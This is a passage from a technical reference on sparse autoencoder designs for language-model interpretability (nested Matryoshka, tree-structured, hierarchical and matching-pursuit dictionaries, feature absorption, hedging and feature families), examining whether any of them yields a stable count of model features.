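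In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained five nested SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents and prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They trained each on 500 million tokens, with between 20 and 320 latents active per token, and compared them with six other designs. At an L0 of 40, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. Identifying a first letter took one latent on average in the nested dictionary and three in the ordinary one.

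The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the model's activations slightly less well than the BatchTopK SAE, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72%. Some loss was to be expected, since absorption is an efficient way to use a limited number of active latents. At the higher settings of L0, feeding either SAE's reconstructions back into Gemma worsened its predictions by about the same amount. Training the Matryoshka SAE with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

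Nested latents also did better on two tests of whether a dictionary keeps concepts apart. One starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which nurses are always women, and measures how far deleting the gender latents corrects it. The other deletes the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work. On 35 ordinary classification tasks, the nested design was the best of the seven at low L0. On models trained only to play chess or Othello, it showed no clear advantage, and it fell somewhat behind when L0 exceeded about 150. Bussmann and colleagues suspect that it fell behind at high L0 because the chess model is small, with activation vectors of only 512 numbers.

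They then varied the total size, training dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and averaging the scores over three settings of L0. On almost every measure, the nested design improved or held steady with size, while the alternatives often got worse. This is the strongest evidence for their position, because absorption gets worse in an ordinary SAE as the dictionary grows. The evidence on absorption comes from a single family of features, the first letters of words. Spelling is convenient to test because the right answer is known, but spelling features may not behave like the features an auditor would want to count.

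### What the inner levels contain

To compare prefixes with separately trained dictionaries, Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE whose prefixes contained 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and all 36,864 of its latents. They also trained five BatchTopK dictionaries, each matched to one prefix in size and L0. The separate dictionaries explained more of the variance at every size. The gap between the two approaches in how well Gemma could predict text from the reconstructions narrowed as the prefixes grew.

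The average number of active latents per token (L0) was 22 for the first prefix and 25, 27, 29 and 32 for the successively larger ones. The first 2,304 latents, 6% of the dictionary, therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of all activations. A typical latent in that group fired on roughly one token in 100, compared with about one in 6,000 for a typical latent among the last 18,432.

The nesting sorts latents largely by how much error they remove across the data, which depends in large part on how often they fire. The inner levels therefore collect common features. These are often broad, like the feature for female words in children's stories, but a broad feature can also be rare. A feature for deception, for example, would rarely fire on ordinary web text, so it would probably end up in an outer block, among latents for particular names and phrases.

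The meta-autoencoders described earlier explained 55% of the variance for the ordinary dictionary and 42% for the nested one, but they would explain some of it even if the latents' directions shared no structure. A meta-autoencoder with a quarter as many entries as there are latents could copy a quarter of the directions and ignore the rest, which would already explain about 25%. Subtracting this 25% leaves 30 points of shared structure for the ordinary dictionary and 17 for the nested one, a larger relative improvement than the drop from 55% to 42%.

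### Counting within a level

The number of latents in a prefix, like the number of meta-latents, can't serve as a count of features because the designer sets it. The designer also chooses the number of levels. A level can yield an informative count only if an outside criterion determines which of its latents to include.

The first-letter task provides such a criterion for one small set of features. With one latent per letter, the nested dictionary would give the correct count of 26 letter features, while the ordinary dictionary, with three per letter, would give 78. But this works because the researchers knew about the letters in advance and built a test for them. It can't be used to count kinds of features that nobody has thought to test for.

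A count of all the latents in a nested dictionary would not be split-robust either, because nested training keeps the parent alongside its children. An ideal Matryoshka SAE might represent base64 with the original broad latent and three narrower ones, making four where the ordinary dictionary had three. A researcher who wants to count base64 once needs a rule for telling which of the four is the parent. The order of the blocks helps only a little, since one latent can come before another without the two being related.

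The closest thing to a test of whether a count based on some outside criterion holds when the prefix sizes change comes from Bussmann and colleagues. They trained versions with three, five (the usual number) and ten prefixes on 200 million tokens each, all with 65,536 latents in total. The smallest prefix had 8,192 latents in the three-prefix version, 2,048 in the five and 384 in the ten. Compared with five prefixes, three harmed Gemma's predictions less but made absorption worse. Ten improved absorption slightly but made the predictions and the automated interpretability scores considerably worse. They concluded that the exact number isn't critical and that five is a reasonable compromise.

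None of these quality measurements is a count. They don't show whether the 384 latents of the smallest prefix reappear among the first 2,048 of another version, or whether a similar number of latents pass some fixed test in all three. The scaling runs from 4,000 to 65,000 latents have the same limitation. A steady absorption score means that the broad latents being tested survive when the dictionary grows. Any stable count would require this, but the score doesn't show how many broad latents there are. The growth exponent of a level-based count is therefore unknown.

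A dictionary trained with random prefixes has an order but no fixed boundaries, and it performs almost as well as one with five distinct levels. This gives some reason to doubt that the language model's features fall into well-separated levels. If they did, putting the boundaries in the right places should presumably matter more.

### Feature hedging

Nesting keeps broad latents whole but makes them prone to hedging, because an inner prefix is in effect a very narrow SAE. Hedging, described in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), occurs when a dictionary has too few latents to give each of two correlated features its own, so the latent for one takes in part of the other. David Chanin also led the 2024 work on absorption, a nearly opposite fault that sparsity pressure causes when features form a hierarchy, and that gets worse as the dictionary widens. Hedging is caused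 by the reconstruction error and needs only a correlation between features, and it gets worse as the dictionary narrows.

The simplest demonstration has two perpendicular features and an SAE with one latent. Feature 1 occurs on a quarter of inputs, and feature 2 occurs on a fifth of those inputs and no others. The trained latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, although a latent pointing exactly along feature 1 would be best for interpretability.

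A short calculation, which leaves out the SAE's offsets, gives nearly the same figure. Let the latent point at an angle $\theta$ from feature 1 towards feature 2, and let it fire in proportion to the input's component in that direction. Feature 1 occurs alone with probability 0.2 and with feature 2 with probability 0.05, so the amount of squared length that the latent recovers on average is

$$0.2\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

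This is largest where $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, or $\theta \approx 13°$, which makes the ratio of the two components $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$. Tilting the latent lowers the average error from 0.050 to 0.038, so the mixture is better under the reconstruction loss.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because feature 2 never occurs alone, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of feature 2, and a stronger penalty didn't help there either. A stronger penalty did help when the features were positively correlated but not nested, provided the correlation was weak enough. Giving the SAE a second latent removed the mixing in both non-hierarchical cases.

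To look for hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it on 250 million tokens. They trained an unmodified copy on the same tokens. If old latents had been carrying parts of features that lacked their own latent, the new latents should draw those parts out. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ be the difference between the decoder direction of old latent $i$ in the extended SAE and in the copy. The hedging degree is

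$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of old latents, $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space that the new latents span, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects onto the span of 64 random directions as a control for noise.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. It was far stronger at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. They also added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most tracked "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use, so it had apparently been carrying part of the narrower feature.

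The first prefix in the main Matryoshka experiment has 2,048 latents, which is well within the range where ordinary SAEs hedge heavily. Its latents are partly protected from hedging because they also take part in the larger reconstructions, where other latents can represent the missing features separately. How well this protects them depends on how heavily training weights each prefix.

### Reweighting the levels

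Chanin and colleagues show the balance in a toy with one parent feature and three children. The parent occurs on a quarter of inputs, and each child on 15% of the inputs that contain the parent. Their Matryoshka SAE has four latents and an inner prefix of just one, the parent's. They multiply the loss of each prefix by a coefficient $\beta_i$, so that the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i \left(\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\|_2^2 + \lambda S_i\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

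where $S_i$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m_i$ latents.

With the inner coefficient at zero, the model is an ordinary SAE. The parent latent's encoder acquires negative components of the three child features, so the latent stops firing when they appear, which is absorption. At the other extreme, only the inner loss trains the parent latent, and its encoder acquires positive components of the child features, which is hedging. At a coefficient of 0.25, the two effects roughly cancel and all four latents are nearly perfect. Training in this toy model began at the correct solution, so the results show which solutions are stable but give little evidence about which ones an SAE would find from a random start.

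A single coefficient can't always eliminate both hedging and absorption. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best compromise was a coefficient of about 0.17, which still left some hedging of the most common child and some absorption of the rarest. Real features have children of very different frequencies, so Chanin and colleagues suggest that a separate coefficient for each latent might work better.

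They also tried the idea on Gemma 2 2B, with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. They set each prefix's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger prefix's weight, and trained ten SAEs for each multiple. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost prefix roughly a third of the weight of the outermost, did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, single-latent classification and one of the two tests of concept separation. Absorption stayed low. Heavier inner weights did better on the other test, and they don't fully understand why, since the two tests should measure the same thing.

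Two variations that Bussmann and colleagues tried fit this account. In one, they weighted each prefix by the number of latents it added, which improved Gemma's predictions but increased absorption. With five prefixes in their usual proportions, the innermost would get a seventeenth of the outermost's weight, a much larger reduction than Chanin and colleagues recommend. In the other, they stopped the larger prefixes from influencing the early latents. At low L0 this reduced absorption further but made classification from a few latents worse, as one would expect if the early latents were hedging.

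Absorption changes which inputs a latent fires on and can hide a parent feature completely, while hedging tilts the latent's direction. In the two-feature example, the tilted latent still has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true feature, so a matching rule with a threshold of 0.7 would pair them. A count based on matching directions could therefore still work under moderate hedging. Hedging is more likely to affect a criterion based on how precisely a latent detects its feature, because a latent that also responds to the feature's neighbours might fail. The neighbours that get mixed in are those without a latent in the prefix, so the same broad latent may pass such a test at one prefix size and fail it at another.

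### A core of 197 latents

Two nested training runs may put different latents in the inner prefix. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to isolate the latents that remain useful when training restarts. Their procedure comes closest to giving a number that the designer didn't set directly.

They started with a published Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, and scored the latents of its innermost prefix by their effect on the language model. Let $a_j$ be the activation of latent $j$ on some token, $\mathbf{d}_j$ its decoder direction, and $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation vector, which gives the sensitivity of the loss to a small change in each direction. The score on that token is

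$$\left|\,a_j\;\mathbf{g}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}\,\right|.$$

Each latent's overall score is the 99th percentile of its scores over many tokens, so latents that matter a great deal on some inputs score highly, but a single outlier doesn't determine the result. Martin-Linares and Ling then kept a core, the smallest set of latents that together held 90% of the total score.

For the next cycle, Martin-Linares and Ling copied only the core latents' encoder directions into a new SAE and froze them. They trained everything else from scratch, including the core's decoder directions. The core latents were included in every prefix and exempt from the sparsity limit. After training, they scored the core and the new innermost prefix together and selected a new core from them. They ran seven cycles on 500 million tokens. The cores of the last two cycles shared 197 latents, about 0.3%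 of the dictionary.

As a check, they trained one SAE with this core and another with a core of the same size made of random directions. The SAE with the random core soon stopped using it almost entirely, while the other kept using its core throughout training. New SAEs built around the 197 latents matched or beat standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, particularly absorption, but their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply when few latents could be active.

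The 197 latents are therefore useful to the autoencoder, but it's doubtful that 197 is a count of anything in the language model. These latents were selected in both cycle 6 and cycle 7, so a latent could be included without having been selected in the first five. The later cycles also didn't rediscover the latents independently, because the latents' encoder directions were already in place and their exemption from the sparsity limit gave them a further advantage. Finding the same latent in new training runs without this help would be much better evidence that it is a stable unit.

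The result also depends on several settings. A cut-off other than 90% would give a different core, and changing the size of the innermost prefix, which supplies the new candidates, might do so too. Sparsity had a particularly strong effect. In trials of four cycles, substantial numbers of latents carried over from one core to the next only with 160 or 320 active latents per token. Few did between 20 and 80, the range many researchers use, and training broke down at 640. Martin-Linares and Ling did not vary the size of the dictionary, so the core's growth exponent is not yet known.

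### Nested training in Gemma Scope 2

Nested training is now used in large public collections of SAEs. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December, with SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The technical report, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), confirms that the team used Matryoshka training. On its product page, *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind credits the method with helping SAEs find more useful concepts and fix flaws. But the technical report lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help to resolve feature splitting as an open problem. Neel Nanda is an author of both this report and the original Matryoshka paper.

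The collection makes that question easier to study because it includes residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents for four layers of each model. Anyone with a criterion for which latents to count could measure a growth exponent on these nested dictionaries without training their own.

McDougall and colleagues also found an obstacle to counting the features of a whole model. To initialize an SAE that spans several layers, they combined prefixes from the single-layer SAEs. Many of the latents were redundant because different layers had latents for roughly the same concept, so the researchers went through the layers in order and removed any latent that closely matched one already chosen. Adding up the counts from separate layers would therefore count some features several times, even if the count within each layer were stable.

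## Dictionaries with explicit parent and child latents

Some newer dictionary designs build in links between broad latents and the narrow latents that belong to them. A researcher needs these links to count base64 once, and a nested dictionary doesn't record them. With the links, a researcher could count the roots (latents with no parent), the latents at a given depth, or the trees (roots with at least one descendant).

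### When one latent is the parent of another

The usual test is activation coverage, which requires the parent to be active whenever the child is. In practice, researchers compute the fraction of inputs activating the child that also activate the parent, and accept the pair if this fraction exceeds a threshold close to 1.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue that this condition is necessary but insufficient. One problem is that very frequent latents can meet it too easily. A latent in one of their dictionaries fired on 20% of test tokens and had no meaning they could identify, yet it had perfect coverage of most of the more selective latents, so this test would count it as their parent. Chance alone would give coverage of only about 0.2, so the latent must also have fired disproportionately on the tokens where those latents fired.

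Weak activations cause the other failure. A latent for time words such as "weekdays" and "morning" covered a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only slightly active on the political words, but coverage counts any activation above zero as firing.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear classifier to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and take its weights as the direction of the child's concept, $\mathbf{d}^*$. With decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_p$ for the parent and $\mathbf{d}_c$ for the child, the score is

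$$S(p,c) = \min(\mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_c,\; \mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_p).$$

Both latents must help reconstruct the concept. In the experiments, a pair passes if both of its directions are among the five dictionary directions closest to $\mathbf{d}^*$. The political latent scores much lower than the time latent's real children.

Coverage is still necessary. For a latent that represents "Monday", a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was closer to $\mathbf{d}^*$ than the time latent was, presumably because "Monday" starts with "Mon". Under the reconstruction condition alone, the prefix latent would have been a better parent than the time latent.

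Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, also require that the parent usually fire at least as strongly as the child, which would probably rule out the time latent's faint response to political words. The parent's activation should also tend to rise with the child's. They call it soft absorption when the parent's activation falls instead, because the child gradually suppresses the parent without switching it off. They found that both ordinary and soft absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies in SAEs trained on visual data.

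### Building the tree during training

The Tree SAE divides its latents into ordered layers. Each latent has one parent in an earlier layer or hangs from an imaginary root that is always active. If $f_i$ is the activation that the encoder computes for latent $i$, and $p(i)$ is its parent, the activation it actually uses is

$$f_i^*(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} f_i(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } f_{p(i)}^*(\mathbf{x}) > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

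This gate guarantees perfect activation coverage. Cao and colleagues use the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE, with layers in place of blocks, to encourage the reconstruction condition.

Cao and colleagues explain why this should help with a calculation for one parent and one child. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosine similarities of their decoder directions with $\mathbf{d}^*$. If the two decoder directions are perpendicular, the ordinary loss and the two-level loss are proportional to

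$$1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2.$$

An unrelated parent with a perfect child ($S_p = 0$, $S_c = 1$) gives an ordinary loss of 0, so ordinary training doesn't penalize it. The two-level loss is 1, because the parent alone reconstructs none of the concept. An equal division, with both similarities at 0.71, gives a two-level loss of 0.5. The two-level loss is lowest when the parent copies the child's concept ($S_p = 1$, $S_c = 0$), an outcome that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation explains why unrelated parents should be rare, but not why the parent stays general. Presumably it stays general because it has several children, and one direction can't copy all their concepts.

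Cao and colleagues also set the number of children per parent during training. They sum the reconstruction loss over all tokens where each parent fires, then allocate children so that the smallest loss per child is as large as possible. If two parents have losses of 90 and 30 and there are four children to allocate, the first gets three and the second gets one. Only dead children change parents. Halfway through training, all remaining dead latents move to the imaginary root, where they can fire freely.

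On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs with two and four layers roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and reconstructed the activations better. They did slightly worse on composition. Siblings fired together at an average rate below 3%, so the children of a parent were mostly distinct.

To test the links, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents per dictionary and checked their children against the reconstruction condition. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other designs, where the researchers had to find the pairs by coverage. However, searching a Tree SAE by coverage worked almost as well as using its stored links, so most of the advantage seems to come from the latents that Tree SAE training produces. Some stored links fail the condition, so a count that relies on them would include false families. Tree SAEs also have more dead latents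 than the other designs, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid gate.

### A small dictionary inside each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a separate small SAE to every top-level latent. Their starting point is earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a "dog" direction and a second vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The vectors for different breeds lie in a subspace with few dimensions. The reconstruction copies this arrangement:

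$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \in K} \big( z_j \mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{U}_j\, s_j(\mathbf{V}_j \mathbf{x}) \big).$$

Here $K$ is the set of the 32 most active top-level latents, with activations $z_j$ and directions $\mathbf{d}_j$. The matrix $\mathbf{V}_j$ maps the input to a space of four or eight dimensions, $s_j$ is the small SAE, and $\mathbf{U}_j$ maps its output back. Each small SAE has 16 or 64 sublatents and activates one at a time. If the "dog" latent isn't among the 32, its sublatents aren't computed, so the computation required is close to that of an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level latents.

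Muchane and colleagues trained a hierarchical SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. One latent for airports had sublatents for American airports, airport size and the word "airport". The hierarchical SAE reconstructed activations much better than an ordinary SAE with as many latents as the hierarchical one had at its top level, but it could have 64 latents active per token, while the ordinary SAE had only 32. On the first-letter task, the hierarchical SAE had less absorption, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary widened.

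They also tested whether the SAEs inflate feature counts by learning separate latents for the same thing in different languages, such as a French full stop and an English one. They translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight in the hierarchical SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary one. For French and Spanish, the averages were 5.1 and 4.4. The hierarchical SAE therefore reduces this duplication modestly.

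*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adapts this scheme for image classifiers. It notes that sublatents could have small SAEs of their own, which would add more levels, but it tests only two levels, such as "apple" and "red apple".

### Picking directions one after another

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, leave the dictionary flat and change how the encoder selects latents. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that starts with the whole activation vector as the remainder, $\mathbf{r}_0 = \mathbf{x}$, and repeats two steps:

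$$j_t = \arg\max_j\, \mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{r}_t, \qquad \mathbf{r}_{t+1} = \mathbf{r}_t - (\mathbf{d}_{j_t} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)\,\mathbf{d}_{j_t}.$$

It picks the direction that best matches the remainder, subtracts the remainder's component along that direction, and repeats. The new remainder is always perpendicular to the direction just picked.

This stepwise selection suits hierarchies in which parent and child directions are perpendicular but siblings resemble each other. Suppose a parent $\mathbf{p}$ is perpendicular to two children, $\mathbf{c}_1$ and $\mathbf{c}_2$, which have a similarity of 0.5. On the input $2\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}_1$, the first step picks $\mathbf{p}$ and leaves $\mathbf{c}_1$. The second step picks $\mathbf{c}_1$, which leaves nothing for $\mathbf{c}_2$ to reconstruct. On the input $\mathbf{p} + 2\mathbf{c}_1$, though, the child is picked first. The order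 depends on how strongly each feature is present, so it doesn't reliably identify the parent.

Costa and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children separate but made the siblings' directions too different. The MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure as long as the siblings weren't too similar. On four image models, it also reconstructed activations better than other designs with the same number of active latents.

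The results on language are less encouraging. Cao and colleagues trained an MP-SAE on GPT-2 Small, and it had the best reconstruction of any design they tried. But it did worse than an ordinary SAE on absorption and splitting, and its latents were harder to interpret. Costa and colleagues present the method as a tool for studying one kind of structure and do not claim that it is a better SAE in general.

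An MP-SAE doesn't store links between parent and child latents, so a researcher who wants to count roots has to find those links afterwards. Merging latents with similar directions would be risky here because it could combine siblings that the dictionary correctly keeps apart. The directions in an MP-SAE's dictionary overlap more than those in a standard SAE's, even though the directions selected for the same input overlap less.

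### Which numbers come from the data

| Design | Set by the researcher | Found in training or use |
|---|---|---|
| Tree SAE (Cao and colleagues) | Number of layers and of latents in each | Each latent's parent, and how many children each parent has |
| Hierarchical SAE (Muchane and colleagues) | Number of top-level latents, 16 or 64 sublatents for each, two levels | What each latent represents, and which sublatents fire |
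| MP-SAE (Costa and colleagues) | Dictionary size | Which latents it picks for each input, and how many if it stops at a chosen error |

The hierarchical SAE fixes the number of root latents and the number of child latents per root, so counting either one only recovers a hyperparameter. For example, a root latent for question words gets as many child latents as one for dogs. Counting only the child latents that fire regularly would be more informative, provided that the unneeded ones don't fire.

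The two-layer Tree SAE has at least 6,144 roots, because every latent in its first layer is a root. Any of the 18,432 second-layer latents attached to the imaginary root is also a root, but Cao and colleagues don't report how many there are. Some are attached there because they were dead halfway through training, which is a poor reason to count them as separate families. If all the other second-layer latents have first-layer parents, the first-layer latents have at most three children each on average.

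Training allocates children to parents according to reconstruction error. A parent that fires often accumulates more error than one that fires rarely, so it gets more children even if both have the same number of natural subtypes. The size of a tree therefore partly reflects how often its root fires.

Cao and colleagues also trained Tree SAEs with 6,144 and 49,152 latents. They kept the layers in the same proportions, so the first layer of the two-layer version grew from 1,536 to 6,144 to 12,288 latents, and the growth exponent of the first-layer roots is exactly 1 by design. The number of active latents grew in proportion too, from 8 to 32 to 64, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and sparsity. The Tree SAE did better than the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting at the smallest size and about equally well at the largest. It also had more valid parent-child pairs across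 the three sizes. Like the Matryoshka scores, these results don't show whether the same roots reappear as the dictionary grows.

A more direct experiment would keep the first layer at 6,144 latents and enlarge only the second. If the extra latents became children of existing roots, something other than the settings would be keeping the root count steady. If many attached to the imaginary root instead, the larger dictionary would contain new families.

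### Features with two parents

All the explicit trees described so far give each child one parent. A latent for French scientists could reasonably belong under "French" or "scientist", but in a tree it has to go under one of them or be copied under both. If a Tree SAE has it only under "scientist", the gate guarantees that the "scientist" latent fires on French scientists, but not that the "French" latent does.

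Counts can depend heavily on whether a combination goes under one parent or has a copy under each. For example, ten nationalities and ten professions give 20 parent latents and 100 combinations. The dictionary has 120 latents if each combination goes under one parent, and 220 if it has a copy under each. There are 20 roots either way. But if every combination goes under its profession, only the ten profession roots have descendants, so there are ten trees. Of these counts, only the number of roots doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice.

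Muchane and colleagues found this overlap when they trained a small version of their SAE on the vectors that Gemma uses to choose its output words. "London" activated a latent for cities and another for English things, with a sublatent for Britain under the second. "Chicago" activated latents for cities and for American states. "Queen" activated latents for kings, for women and for words that begin with "qu". Each sublatent belongs to a single top-level latent, so the SAE needs two sublatents to represent the same meaning under two top-level latents.

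Grandien and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a hierarchy as a graph in which a concept may have several parents. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, train a dictionary together with such a graph. For each child $c$, their method compares whole sets of possible parents $P$, including the empty set. All the parents in a set must usually be active when the child is, and together they must resemble the child's contribution to the reconstruction. The score for resemblance, averaged over inputs where the child fires, is

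$$S_{\text{rep}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\| f_c\mathbf{d}_c - \sum_{p \in P} f_p\mathbf{d}_p \big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\| f_c\mathbf{d}_c \|^2}.$$

The method selects a set of parents only if it outperforms competing sets by a margin. The child must also reduce the reconstruction error beyond what its parents achieve, so a "French scientist" latent that adds nothing to "French" and "scientist" doesn't qualify as their child. In a toy model with known links, the method recovered every set of parents exactly. On language-model activations, Shen and colleagues report that its links are more reliable than those from tree-structured designs or those added after training.

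This score conflicts with the geometry behind the other designs. If a child's direction is perpendicular to its parents', $S_{\text{rep}}$ is negative, however closely their meanings are related. Costa and colleagues designed the MP-SAE for that arrangement, and parent and child directions in a Tree SAE are nearly perpendicular, with an average similarity of 0.044. A dictionary that separates "dog" from what is distinctive about corgis could therefore fail this test. Shen and colleagues' training also moves the shared part out of the child and into the parents, which reduces the overlap that the score measures.

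Allowing several parents also merges the trees, although a latent such as "French scientist" appears only once and the roots are still well defined. In the example with ten nationalities and ten professions, the 100 combinations connect all 20 roots into a single group, so the number of connected groups would be one.

Shen and colleagues' method also adds latents where reconstruction errors keep occurring in the same direction, and stops when both the graph and the latents' contributions have nearly stopped changing. Training therefore partly determines the dictionary's final size, but so do the starting dictionary and several thresholds. Running the method from starting dictionaries of different sizes would show whether the number of roots converges.

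## Grouping latents into families after training

All of these designs require training a new dictionary. Researchers can use less compute by keeping an existing SAE, sorting its latents into groups and counting the groups. On this view, splitting distorts the count little as long as researchers can recognise the fragments and regroup them.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) named these groups "feature families" in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained separate SAEs on text embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. Each embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole abstract, so a latent fires on an abstract rather than a token. A family lies within one dictionary and consists of a parent latent that fires often and several children that fire less often. Training does not record which latents belong together,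 so the links have to be inferred from how the latents fire.

### The family-finding algorithm

O'Neill and colleagues find families in eight steps:

1. Keep only the latents that a language model can describe well. GPT-4o writes a label for each latent, and GPT-4o-mini uses the label to predict which of six other abstracts activate it. A latent stays if the predictions reach an F1 score of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.8 with the truth.
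2. For each pair of latents $i$ and $j$, count the abstracts $c_{ij}$ on which both fire, and divide by the number $n_i$ on which $i$ fires. The result, $c_{ij}/n_i$, is the share of $i$'s abstracts that also activate $j$.
3. Discard links with a value below 0.1.
4. Build a maximum spanning tree, which is the loop-free set of links with the largest total weight.
5. Point each link in the tree from the more frequent latent to the rarer one.
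6. Start from each latent that no link points to and follow the links as far as they go (a depth-first search). The latents reached from one starting point form a family.
7. Remove the parents and repeat from step 4, for three rounds in total. Later rounds find narrower families that the parents had hidden.
8. Treat two families as duplicates if the members they share make up more than 60% of their combined membership.

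As an invented example, suppose a "galaxies" latent fires on 200 abstracts, "exoplanets" on 60, "dark matter" on 50, "spiral galaxies" on 40 and "dwarf galaxies" on 30. Each pair has two shares, depending on which latent's count is the denominator, and this example uses the larger one.

| Pair | Abstracts with both | Share of the rarer latent's abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, spiral galaxies | 38 | 0.95 |
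| Galaxies, dwarf galaxies | 27 | 0.90 |
| Galaxies, dark matter | 30 | 0.60 |
| Dark matter, dwarf galaxies | 12 | 0.40 |
| Galaxies, exoplanets | 5 | 0.08 |
| Dark matter, spiral galaxies | 3 | 0.08 |
| Spiral galaxies, dwarf galaxies | 2 | 0.07 |

Only the first four links pass the threshold. The fourth would close a loop, so the tree leaves it out and keeps the three links from "galaxies". The first round gives one family of four latents. The second round removes "galaxies", which restores the link between "dark matter" and "dwarf galaxies" and makes them a family of two. The two families share half of the four latents they contain between them, so the second isn't a duplicate. A third round finds no more families, so "exoplanets" doesn't belong to either one.

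The algorithm uses only which latents fire together and which is rarer, so it makes "dark matter" a child of "galaxies" even though dark matter is not a kind of galaxy. The coverage test for explicit trees, which requires a share close to 1, would have excluded it. The number of families also depends on the settings. With a link threshold of 0.5 or an overlap limit of 0.4, the example has one family instead of two.

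A more basic problem is that splitting can raise a count that includes only families with at least two members, so the count isn't split-robust. Suppose a larger dictionary keeps the lone "exoplanets" latent and adds narrower ones for hot Jupiters and planetary transits. Together they form a third family, although the smaller dictionary already covered the topic. Counting lone latents as families of one would fix this.

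### Families at three dictionary sizes

O'Neill and colleagues applied the algorithm to dictionaries of three sizes. They had GPT-4o describe each family as a whole, and called a family clean if the description predicted its activations with an F1 score and a correlation of at least 0.8. They report the median family size and the share of latents in clean families, but not the number of families. The last column below is an estimate of that number, calculated by multiplying the share by the number of latents and dividing by the median size.

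| Abstracts | Latents | Active per abstract ($k$) | Median family size | Share in clean families | Estimated families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 16 | 6 | 0.36 | 184 |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 32 | 6 | 0.31 | 317 |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 64 | 7 | 0.24 | 316 |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 16 | 5 | 0.23 | 141 |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 32 | 5 | 0.30 | 369 |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 64 | 7 | 0.41 | 540 |

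The number of families grows much more slowly than the dictionary in astronomy, but faster than the dictionary in machine learning. Tripling the dictionary size multiplies the number of families by 1.7 in astronomy (a growth exponent of 0.49) and by 3.8 in machine learning (an exponent of 1.22). In astronomy, the estimate is almost the same at the two larger dictionary sizes.

These rough estimates are this reference's own calculations. They use medians where the calculation needs means, so the true number of families is lower if a few families are very large. Overlap between families makes the true number higher than estimated, because a latent in two families adds to the size of both but counts only once in the share. The estimates are also sensitive to small changes. If the median size in the largest astronomy dictionary were 6 instead of 7, the estimate would be 369, and the apparent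 plateau would disappear.

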